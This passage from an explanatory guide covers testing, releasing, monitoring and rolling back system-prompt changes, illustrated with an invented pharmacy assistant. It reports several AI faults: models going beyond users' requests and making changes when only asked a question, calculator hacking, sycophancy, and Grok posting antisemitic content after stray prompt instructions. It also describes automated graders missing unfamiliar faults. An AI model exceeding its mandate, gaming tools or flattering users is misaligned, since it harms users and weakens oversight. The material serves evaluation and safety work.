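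The invented pharmacy needs only a simple simulator. If the assistant makes the same order lookup under the new prompt as under the old one, the simulator can return the stored result. For a new lookup, it could query a copy of the database from the day of the conversation. It should record refunds and cancellations without carrying them out, so the team can see what the assistant tried to do.

### Comparing two prompts on the same conversations

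Williams and colleagues used replay to test new models. Using it to test a new prompt is a reasonable inference from their work, because the five steps are the same whether the new replies come from different weights or different instructions. But their accuracy figures may not apply to prompts, because a new prompt may change behaviour less than a new model does, and replay performed worst on small changes.

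Some evidence suggests that a system prompt can affect the faults that replay measures. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI has observed that this behaviour can be more pronounced when the system prompt stresses persistence.

To test a prompt, the team should keep the model, tools and settings fixed and replay each conversation twice, once with the seed prompt and once with the new one. The seed prompt's original replies came from the live system, so comparing them with simulated replies would mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of the simulation. When both sets of replies are simulated, most distortions affect them equally. OpenAI took this approach in its GPT-5.6 forecasts, replaying the same conversations through both the old model and the new one.

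The team should also avoid changing the model and the prompt at the same time. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding work, each model had its own system prompt, so some of Astra's improvement could be due to the prompt.

The invented pharmacy's repaired prompt made no harmful errors on the pharmacist's 60 new safety questions. Suppose the team now tests it by replaying past conversations. A random sample of 20,000 would contain only about 400 conversations on medicine safety, so the team draws a separate sample of 4,000 on that topic. The judge flags suspicious replies, and the pharmacist confirms which are harmful.

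| Invented pharmacy's replayed safety conversations | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Both replies harmful | 40 |
| Only the seed prompt's reply harmful | 12 |
| Only the repaired prompt's reply harmful | 32 |
| Neither reply harmful | 3,916 |

The rate of harmful replies is 1.3% with the seed prompt and 1.8% with the repaired one. If b is the number of conversations in which only the seed's reply is harmful, c the number in which only the new prompt's is, and n the total, then

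difference = (c − b)/n

standard error ≈ √(b + c)/n

This gives a difference of 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.8. In 10,000 safety conversations a month, the repaired prompt would produce about 50 more harmful replies. The pharmacist could easily have missed this with 60 questions, because a prompt with a harmful error rate of 1.8% would pass such a test about a third of the time.

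If the team had replayed a different 4,000 conversations through each prompt and found the same two rates, the interval would have included zero. Some conversations are difficult for any prompt, and pairing, which means replaying the same conversations through both prompts, keeps them from adding noise to the comparison.

The team then needs to find out what the 32 conversations have in common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes sorting flagged coding sessions by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, these groups covered 86.4% of the flags and showed that much of the difference between two models came from specific behaviours, such as making changes when the user had only asked a question. At the invented pharmacy, most of the 32 might involve customers who mention a second medicine only in passing, and the team would then know what to repair.

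Tracking many faults also produces false alarms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested each change at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If the invented pharmacy did this with 20 faults whose rates hadn't changed, about two would appear to have changed. The team should retest such results on new conversations, as it would an unexpectedly bad slice.

### Errors by the grader

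Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so replay depends on an automated judge, and most of its flags can be false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and the invented pharmacy's judge catches all of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Only about one flag in 11 would be correct. The pharmacist should therefore read the flagged replies, and a random sample of the others to look for faults the judge missed, before anyone calculates a rate.

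Graders are also weaker at recognising faults that their instructions don't describe. For coding agents, OpenAI's grader gave the correct severity rating or higher in 97.6% of attempts on 21 real sessions that people had labelled as serious. When OpenAI removed the relevant kind of fault from the instructions, the grader still rated 95% of serious cases as at least moderately bad, but fewer than half as serious. Since OpenAI's staff mainly read the cases rated serious, they could easily overlook a new kind of fault.

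### What old conversations leave out

In a replayed conversation, the assistant's earlier messages all come from the old configuration, which can hide harm that a new prompt would do. If the invented pharmacy's recording already includes the assistant's question about other medicines and the customer's answer, the new prompt will probably produce the right warning, even if an assistant using the new prompt would never have asked that question. The team should therefore report results for the first reply separately, because the old prompt did not influence anything before it.

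Replay also stops after one new reply, so the team can't see whether the customer understood the warning or bought the tablets anyway. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they were estimating how often replies contain faults. A team that wants to know whether customers end up safer needs a test with real people.

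The mix of conversations changes too. Conversations recorded in spring would include few of the flu-remedy questions customers ask in winter, and none from customers who arrive after the pharmacy adds a new service. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest that using the most recent conversations would reduce the error.

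### Privacy and the use of public conversations

Replay requires access to people's private messages, and privacy safeguards affect what it can measure. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so its rates don't cover those uses.

Removing personal details can also distort the results. OpenAI suspected that this had led its grader to label some GPT-5.5 replies as fabricated when they weren't. At the invented pharmacy, deleting a child's date of birth could remove the age needed to work out the right dose. Replacing the date with "aged 4" would keep the question answerable and protect the child's identity better than the full date would.

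Outside researchers have no access to such records, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the real rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. Predictions from the public data correctly identified which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9% of the time, only moderately better than chance.

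WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the people in those chats had never used that model. It was much less useful for faults related to tools and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other faults. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

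A pharmacy that has never had an assistant could use public conversations to look for common faults before releasing its first one. These would probably include few questions about its own deliveries or prescriptions, and no conversations in which the assistant looks up an order. Customers' emails to the pharmacy's staff would be closer to what the assistant will face, but the pharmacy could use them only if the customers had agreed.

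## Limited release, live comparison and rollback

Replay shows how a new prompt handles old conversations, but eventually the team has to try it in live conversations with customers. It can do this in stages, exposing more customers each time. Before the first stage, the team should check that the live system sends the model the same prompt they tested. In July 2025, such a mismatch led Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to praise Hitler in public.

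### How outdated instructions got into Grok's prompt

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly. xAI described its usual tests in a statement that the web page *groks instructies* reproduces in full. The company first tests a new model in isolation, then connects it to Grok's system prompt and tools and tests the whole system, including on the kinds of people who use X.

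At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the model receives a request. The update triggered outdated code, which added an old set of instructions to Grok's prompt. The model stayed the same, and xAI reported no effect on other services that use its models.

The next day, Grok posted antisemitic comments. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that it linked Jewish surnames to left-wing extremism, named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and embraced the name MechaHitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI's staff noticed the problem that morning and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m., after the old instructions had been live for 16 hours.

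xAI ran ablations to find the cause and blamed three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

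This explanation may be incomplete. In TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025), the historian Angus Johnston points out that Grok itself started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, in a thread with no earlier bigotry. Copying the thread's tone can't explain that post, although the line about offending people might. Czopek reports that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public prompt over the preceding weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI's statement doesn't mention that edit, so we don't know whether it contributed, alone or with the old instructions.

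Two months earlier, someone bypassed xAI's review process and edited the prompt, and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI then promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock. Reviewing prompt edits would probably not have prevented the July failure, because the extra text came from a change in the code.

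### Recording what the model receives

The invented pharmacy's team should give each prompt a version number and save every change, even to a comma, as a new version. This lets the team restore an old prompt exactly, but it wouldn't reveal a fault like Grok's, where the code adds text to the correct version. The team therefore also needs to record the fully assembled prompt, meaning all the text that reaches the model, including the date, order history, tool descriptions and anything else the code adds.

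A program can check the prompt text in each live request with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. The program replaces the parts that should vary, such as the customer's message, with fixed placeholders, then computes the fingerprint and compares it with those of the prompts the team tested. It raises an alarm if it finds no match. The team can record the rest of the configuration by storing the model version, settings and tool list with the fingerprint.

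The check should run after every code change, even if nobody has edited the prompt. Google's *Canarying Releases* notes that new software or new configuration triggers most of the company's incidents. Full prompts can contain private medical details, so the pharmacy could keep every fingerprint but delete most of the full texts after a few weeks.

### The stages of a release

Once the served prompt matches the tested one, the team can begin exposing it to live traffic.

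| Stage | What it can detect | Who bears the risk | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow run | Errors in assembling the prompt, slow or failed replies, faults on current requests | Almost nobody, though a second system processes customers' messages | A planned number of conversations without an unexplained failure |
| Limited release | Common faults, and customers' reactions to the new replies | The few customers who get the new prompt | A serious fault, or the planned number of conversations |
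| A/B test | Differences in frequent outcomes, such as complaints or repeated questions | Everyone in the group with the worse prompt | A stopping rule chosen in advance |
| Full release with monitoring | Rare or seasonal faults, and changes in the model | All customers | A rollback or the next release |
| Rollback | Whether the fault disappears with the old prompt | Customers who already received bad replies, and those who lose improvements | Confirmation that the old configuration is live and the fault has gone |

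In a shadow run, which Google calls traffic teeing, the live system sends a copy of each request to the new configuration and discards its reply, so the customer sees only the old prompt's reply. Unlike replay, a shadow run uses current requests and the real code that assembles prompts, so it could catch a mistake like xAI's.

As in replay, the shadow copy must not carry out refunds or cancellations. Google also warns that the two systems can interfere with each other through shared components. For example, if the new prompt reuses an order lookup result that the old prompt cached, it may seem faster than it is.

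In long conversations, a shadow run has the same weakness as replay, because each customer responds to the old prompt's reply. It also wouldn't show how people might exploit a new fault. Part of the damage in Grok's case came from users who saw its posts and goaded it further.

### What 1% of the traffic can show

A limited release, also called a canary release, gives the new configuration to a small share of customers for a limited time. It works best against common faults. If the invented pharmacy released a prompt that caused a fault in one out of five replies and took 16 hours to notice, about 2,200 conversations would go wrong at full traffic, compared with about 22 at 1% of traffic.

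Rare faults are a different matter. At 1% of traffic, the new prompt handles about 1,170 conversations a week. If a fault occurs once in 2,000 conversations, the chance that it doesn't appear at all in the first week is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,170 ≈ 56%

By the rule of three, the team would need about 6,000 conversations, which would take just over five weeks, for a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once. Somebody also has to notice the fault when it occurs. If the judge misses half of such faults, the chance of a week without a warning rises to about 75%.

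Even if one fault in 2,000 conversations sounds tolerable, the team should check where the faults occur. If they all occur in conversations about medicine safety, they affect one such conversation in 40. The limited release includes only about 23 conversations on that topic each week, so the overall figures provide very little information about it.

Google recommends increasing the share of traffic in steps. The first step should be small and rely on obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later steps can use subtler measures because they include enough traffic for the results to be meaningful. The invented pharmacy might hold each step for at least a week, since weekend customers may ask different questions from weekday customers.

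The team should compare the new prompt with the old one over the same period. Comparing this week with last week would confuse the effect of the prompt with that of a postal strike or a flu outbreak. The team should also report the results for each prompt separately. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, which is easy to overlook.

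Assigning whole customers to a prompt, instead of individual messages, also keeps one prompt's errors from being attributed to the other. With message-level assignment, if the new prompt omits a question about warfarin and the old one handles the customer's next message, a bad reply caused by the omission may be counted against the old prompt.

### Looking at the results every day

Checking a live test daily lets a team stop as soon as it sees harm, but an ordinary statistical test is designed for a single check. If the team runs one at the 5% level on each of ten days and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Testing only at the end avoids this, but customers could suffer from an obvious fault for all ten days.

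A sequential test solves the problem by controlling the chance of a false alarm across all looks at the data combined. A simple version for complaints works like a gambler's stake in a fair game. Suppose the invented pharmacy assigns the same number of customers to each prompt. It starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for every complaint about the new prompt and by 0.5 for every complaint about the seed.

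If the two prompts are equally good, each complaint is equally likely to come from either group, and the average multiplier is 1. A score that starts at 1 and on average neither rises nor falls has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the score after every complaint and stop the release when it reaches 20. Eight complaints in a row about the new prompt would be enough. If there had also been one complaint about the seed, it would take ten about the new prompt.

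*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* develops more flexible tests for counts like these.

That 2020 paper also stresses ending a limited release as soon as harm is evident, to protect the people exposed to it. For a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose for a child, the team should pause the release after one confirmed case, without waiting for a statistical test.

Averages can hide harm in live tests as well. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how Netflix measures the delay before a film starts. An update can leave the average delay unchanged but make the longest delays longer, which hurts the viewers who already had slow connections. Their test therefore compares the whole range of values. For each version, it estimates the share of delays below every possible length and draws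 a margin of error around the resulting curve. With n observations and a false-alarm rate of α, the margin for a single look is

√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

and the margin that stays valid at every look is

0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 1,170 observations and α at 5%, the margin of error is 4 percentage points if the results are checked once, at a planned time, and 8 if they can be checked at any time. Small differences take longer to detect with the wider margin.

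The test stops once there is a point where the margins around the two curves don't overlap. Lindon and colleagues add a second rule that ends the test when any remaining difference must be smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance. Without that rule, a test of two equally good versions could run forever. In two Netflix releases, the method detected a rise in delays after about 65 seconds and a playback failure after 11, where the older approach would have taken at least 30 minutes. The invented pharmacy can't expect results this quickly, because it has far fewer customers and a wrong answer about medicine is less obvious than a film that fails to start.

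### What A/B tests miss

Google describes a limited release as effectively an A/B test, since both compare two groups over the same period. In practice, teams use a limited release to look for damage and a larger A/B test to find out whether customers are better off. The result of the A/B test depends on how the team measures that benefit. If it uses thumbs-up ratings, a flattering prompt can win, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update seemed to do in its A/B test.

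Detecting rare harm requires very large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault has doubled from 1 in 2,000 conversations to 1 in 1,000, the invented pharmacy would need about 47,000 conversations in each group. That would take 40 weeks with 1% of traffic in each group, or less than a week with an equal split of all traffic. Either way, the new prompt would produce about 47 faulty replies, about twice as many as the seed, before the test was likely to detect the difference. A smaller share of traffic would, however, give the pharmacist more time to read individual replies and intervene.

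A two-week test also ends before slow harm appears. A customer might take slightly too much of a painkiller for months before falling ill. The team could keep a small group on the old prompt for longer, but it would then need a way to connect an illness to a conversation from months earlier.

Some of the people at risk never use the assistant. For example, a parent may ask what dose of a medicine to give a child. Grok's posts were public, so limiting the new instructions to 1% of users would have reduced the number of affected posts without limiting who could read them. Michigan Public reports that Poland planned to complain to the European Commission and that Turkey blocked some access to Grok. Comparing satisfaction between two groups of users would miss effects like these.

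### Monitoring after full release

After full release there may be no group left on the old prompt, so the team has to compare new results with earlier ones. Several signals can help, but each arrives late and misses some problems.

| Signal at the invented pharmacy | Typical delay | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes, slow replies and unknown prompt fingerprints | Seconds to minutes | Fluent replies that are wrong |
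| The judge's marks on a sample of replies | Hours | Faults that the judge doesn't recognise |
| Ratings and complaints | Hours to days | Customers who don't know that the advice was wrong |
| The pharmacist's review of a random sample | Days | Most rare faults |
| Reports of injuries | Weeks to months | Injuries that nobody connects to the assistant |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems across the industry. NIST published it as AI 800-4 in March 2026, after three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society.

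Live replies are often hard to assess because there are no correct answers to compare them with, as the pharmacist wrote answers only for the test questions. Experts can supply them later, at a cost. Customer feedback is quicker, but one workshop participant warned that people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. Logs may also be scattered across several systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct what led to a bad reply.

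Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. If the invented pharmacy rewards its team for fewer complaints, the team might make the complaint form harder to find. Rao and colleagues also cite harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that it may be invisible in any one case. A slight increase in needless painkiller purchases could be a harm of this kind.

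The document collects practitioners' concerns. It doesn't measure how common each problem is or set a standard that a company could follow. It also leaves open who should monitor a system, how often, and how to divide the work between people and software. The invented pharmacy's team has to answer those questions itself, preferably by naming someone to respond to each alarm and deciding in advance how large a change should trigger it.

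### When the provider changes the model

A weekly run of the same few hundred questions could take days to reveal that the provider has changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper check, in which a program sends the same short request every hour and records the probabilities the model assigns to the next word or word fragment. Small random variations are normal, so the method compares one set of 24 readings with the next and looks for an unusual shift.

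The researchers tracked 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. Thirty-four of the changes involved models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be more stable. Most of the changes remain unconfirmed because outsiders can't see what the provider did. Two providers declined to share details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

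The method costs an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, but it works only if the provider reveals these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's output and tests it on 131 hosted models. Neither method measures whether the assistant has become better or worse, so an alarm should trigger the same retest as a planned change of model.

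### Rolling back

A rollback returns users to the previous configuration. It is fastest when the old version is still running and the team only has to redirect traffic to it. Google describes keeping two complete copies of a system, which makes switching back trivial but means paying for twice the resources. An old prompt takes up almost no space, but the model, tools and code it ran with must also be available. The team should practise a rollback before the release and confirm afterwards that the fingerprints match the old version.

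The team also shouldn't wait to understand the fault before rolling back. xAI noticed Grok's posts in the morning and disabled Grok at 3:13 p.m., so if "morning" means Pacific time, at least three hours passed. In its statement, xAI didn't explain the delay or say whether it could have restored the previous day's code sooner. At the invented pharmacy, the pharmacist on duty should be able to order a rollback immediately and leave the ablations for later.

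Restoring the old prompt doesn't undo the replies that customers have already received. The team can use the stored fingerprints to find every conversation that used the faulty prompt, and the pharmacist can contact anyone who may have received dangerous advice. The team should also deal with unfinished conversations, since the model would otherwise continue from the faulty replies even with the old prompt restored. Before trying the new prompt again, the team can replay the conversations that revealed the problem, much as xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's behaviour.

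### The objection that live tests experiment on customers

Most people buying medicine from the hypothetical pharmacy would be surprised to learn that it had picked at random which instructions the assistant followed. A medical researcher would normally need patients' consent to assign them randomly to one of two treatments, but the pharmacy might only ask customers to agree to its terms of service.

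Defenders of live tests reply that releasing the prompt to everyone is also an experiment, but one that puts more people at risk and has no comparison group to reveal the harm. This argument is persuasive if the pharmacy would otherwise have released the prompt in full. It doesn't justify testing a prompt that the team already suspects is more dangerous, or skipping the offline checks because live traffic costs less than a pharmacist's time.

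The pharmacy could instead tell customers about the test and let them opt out. It could also ask for volunteers, though volunteers may be more confident with technology than the customers most likely to misunderstand a reply. Formal ethical review would protect customers better but can be slow. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained of waiting months for approval, even for studies exempt from the full rules on human subjects.

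The team could also keep the new prompt away from medicine-safety questions during the test. That would protect customers at first, but the team would learn nothing about the topic that worries it most until full release. At 1% of traffic, a better option is to use the new prompt to draft replies to the 23 or so safety conversations each week and have the pharmacist approve or correct each reply before the customer sees it. Customers would wait longer, and the pharmacy could not keep this up at full release, with more than 2,300 such conversations a week.

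## How much evidence a release needs

After the checks in the previous sections, someone still has to decide whether the invented pharmacy's results together justify a release. That decision is easier if the pharmacy's team first writes down what it expects the assistant to do. "The new prompt is better and safe" is a poor release claim because hardly any result could contradict it.

The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, calls this use of testing claim validation. Its *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) describes this as checking whether a system performs as claimed, within its stated limitations. This question is narrow enough that the answer can often be yes or no. It also matters legally in the US, where consumer protection law offers remedies against companies that make false commercial claims.

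### Writing a claim that evidence can refute

A useful claim specifies the configuration, users, behaviour, rate and period. The users should be similar to those whose requests the team tested. If all the test questions were in English, the claim can't cover customers who write in Polish.

The behaviour needs a definition that two pharmacists would apply the same way, such as "a reply that could injure a customer who followed it". The rate needs a unit, such as replies or conversations. If 1 in 1,000 replies is harmful and a conversation contains five replies, about 1 in 200 conversations will include a harmful one. The claim also needs an end date, because customers' requests change even when the configuration doesn't.

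Many edited prompts are claimed only to be no worse than the old one. This can be harder to support than a claim of improvement, because a small test that finds no difference may have been unable to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 17 published claims that a compressed model, which is smaller and needs less computing power, performs about as well as the original. The audit checks whether each evaluation was large enough to detect the difference described as negligible. It also records whether each claim included a numerical tolerance that someone could have written down before the evaluation ran. A claim can fail this audit and still be true, and several of the 17 probably are.

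Suppose the invented pharmacy's team rewrites its prompt again, using what it learned from the 32 replayed conversations in which only the repaired prompt gave a harmful reply. Before testing this third prompt, the pharmacist decides to tolerate a rate of harmful replies at most 0.2 percentage points above the seed's, or 20 more harmful replies a month. The team then replays 4,000 new conversations about medicine safety. Both prompts give harmful replies in 38 of them, only the seed does in 14, and only the third prompt does in 10. The rates are 1.3% for the seed and 1.2% for the third prompt, and the 95% interval for the third prompt's rate minus the seed's runs from −0.34 to +0.14 percentage points. The upper end is below 0.2, so the evidence supports the claim that the third prompt is within the pharmacist's limit.

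The team was a little lucky that its sample of 4,000 supported the claim. Even if the two prompts were equally safe, a sample of that size would do so only slightly more than a third of the time. An 80% chance would require about 12,000 conversations, more than the pharmacy has on this subject in a month. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the same result would not have supported the claim, so the pharmacist has to choose the tolerance before seeing any results.

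A prompt that is no worse than the seed may also not be good enough. A rate of 1.2% means 120 harmful replies a month, and neither prompt meets the absolute limit of 0.5% that the pharmacist had set. Rejecting the third prompt would not protect customers, because they would still get the seed's replies. It is better to stop both prompts from answering these questions, so the team adds code that detects questions about medicine safety and sends a fixed reply with the pharmacist's phone number and advice on when to call an ambulance. This new configuration needs its own tests.

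### A one-page release record

The invented pharmacy's record for this configuration fits on one page. Configuration 13 is the one customers have now, with the seed prompt.

| Invented pharmacy's release record | Configuration 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | From 11 January to 10 July 2027, for adults who write in English, configuration 14 will answer more questions about deliveries, refunds and prescriptions correctly than configuration 13. Fewer than 0.5% of its replies to medicine-safety questions could injure someone who followed them. |
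| What is being released | Third prompt, fixed model version, safety handover, current order tools; fingerprint on file |
| Accuracy | Threshold: the whole 95% interval for the gain is above zero. Evidence: 1,000 new questions, with the pharmacist checking the judge's marks. Result: a gain of 4 points (1.2 to 6.8). |
| Harmful replies | Threshold: the upper end of the 95% interval is below 0.5%. Evidence: 4,000 newly replayed safety conversations. Result: 5 harmful replies, or 0.13% (0.04% to 0.29%). |
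| Mistaken handovers | Threshold: the upper end of the 95% interval is below 0.5%. Evidence: 4,000 replayed conversations on other subjects. Result: 4 mistakes, or 0.1% (0.03% to 0.26%). |
| Known gaps | Replay tested one reply per conversation. The recordings come from autumn and contain few questions about hay fever. Nobody knows how many customers will ring the number. |
| Who can refuse release | The pharmacist in charge or a named deputy; the prompt's authors cannot overrule them |
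| What forces a retest | A new model version or backup model; an unknown fingerprint; a new service or language; a confirmed harmful reply; the end date |

The last of the known gaps could be the most serious. About 10,000 customers a month will get a phone number instead of the answer they used to get, and some of them will guess rather than call. The record doesn't solve this problem, but it lets the pharmacist see the problem before signing and ask for a trial with real customers.

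Teams rarely publish records this complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

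A longer form probably wouldn't help. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have mostly not adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand, partly because it repeats work they have done elsewhere. The invented pharmacy's software could enter the fingerprint, model version and test results automatically. People would then write only the claim, the thresholds and the gaps, which require judgement.

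### What official guidance covers

The closest American guidance on this subject is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations. NIST introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments due by 31 March. It is voluntary, and its intended readers include companies that deploy models as well as those that build them. In early December 2026, NIST's news list for the centre responsible showed a newer draft on another subject but no final version of AI 800-2, so a company should treat it as a draft.

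Practice 3.3 of the draft concerns "qualified claims". According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST advises evaluators to state their uncertainty and not to generalise results beyond their intended scope. It considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and less suited to tasks where quality is subjective, conditions change or a person is part of the process. By that description, a benchmark suits the pharmacy's parcel questions much better than its medicine questions.

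*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, recommends that a claim state, among other qualifications, whether a person will check the output, since an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by a small advocacy group called The Box Commons, objects that the draft treats evaluation as a single event and doesn't discuss what should trigger another one. This omission is serious for a team that edits its prompt every week, so the invented pharmacy's record has a row for retests.

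AI 800-3, published in February 2026, deals with the statistics. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, calculate different margins of error for benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). Let B be the variance in difficulty between questions, W the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, n the number of questions and k the number of runs of each. The standard errors are then

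benchmark accuracy: √(W / (nk))

generalized accuracy: √((B + W/k) / n)

Suppose a prompt at the invented pharmacy scores 83% on 1,000 questions, each run five times, with B at 0.10 and W at 0.04. The 95% margin is 0.6 points for these particular questions and 2.0 points for questions like them. Running each question a thousand times would almost eliminate the first margin but leave the second at about 2.0, because only new questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions the pharmacist happened to write. Two systems can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions, as NIST's *New Report* notes of some pairs of models.

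Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each system is. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, this gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. It also showed that the language models answered each question about simple tables more consistently than each question about logical fallacies, although they scored about 83% on both sets. The invented pharmacy probably doesn't need such a statistical model to compare two prompts, because it already pairs their results question by question.

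In July 2026, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), added advice for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the US, the UK, the European Union and Japan. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits the claims they can make. It also advises them to validate automated judges against human judgements and to keep full logs, along with the model version, provider, code version and prompt templates.

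NAAIMES allows evaluators to use a language model to optimise their prompts, provided they do so on separate data. It calls failing to keep the data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The invented pharmacy has 1,200 questions, so this split would leave 240 to 360 for the final test. The margin of error would then be about five points, too wide to confirm a three-point gain. The network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. It was better for the pharmacy to tune on 200 questions and keep 1,000 for the final comparison.

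The practices cover tests of what a model can do. They leave out much else that a release decision depends on, including tests of how the model tends to behave, attempts to make it misbehave, and studies of people using it. They also don't cover how to interpret results, so a team could follow every practice and still not know whether a 0.13% rate of harmful replies is acceptable.

Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, published in August 2026, is broader. NIST describes it as a structured approach to assessing the real-world impact of AI systems. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the draft warns that optimising a system for a particular benchmark may not reveal how well it will perform in the real world, a warning that applies directly to prompt optimisers.

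### How the law treats changes to a system in use

Medical-device law is binding and has long covered products that change after approval. In the US, the manufacturer of an authorised device generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them together with the device. In its guidance on such plans for AI, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol.

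A prompt edit could count as such a change, because the prompt helps determine a device's output and the legal test concerns a change's effect, not its length. Whether the rules apply to the invented pharmacy depends on what its assistant is for. Software that tells patients whether they can combine two medicines might be a medical device, while software that tracks parcels is not. The team reduces both its legal exposure and the danger to patients by handing questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist.

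Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned prompt edit that made a high-risk system less accurate than stated in its documentation could therefore be a substantial modification, but an edit within limits that the provider had already set and assessed generally would not be. Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for post-market monitoring, the collection and analysis of data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use.

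These duties do not bind the invented pharmacy in December 2026. An assistant for parcels and refunds is unlikely to be high-risk. An assistant that gave medical advice could be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed an outside body's assessment. Even the Act's original timetable, though, did not apply the high-risk duties to such devices until August 2027. For other high-risk uses, such as hiring, the original date was August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so companies in those fields should check the amended timetable. Europe's separate law on medical devices already applies and has its own rules about changes.

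Both systems reward planning, and the invented pharmacy could use the same idea even if neither applies to it. Its pharmacist could approve a class of edits in advance, such as new wording about refunds, and the tests each edit must pass.

### Does every edit need every check?

Many engineers would object that a full round of checks for every edit also does harm. Suppose the invented pharmacy changes its refund deadline and the assistant gives 500 customers a week the old one. If the checks take three weeks, another 1,500 people get wrong information before a one-line correction is released. These engineers would argue that a held-out test and a fast rollback are enough for a low-stakes edit like this. OpenAI's overnight repair of its sycophantic model supports their view, since the repair was an edit to a system prompt and a slow approval process would have prolonged the harm.

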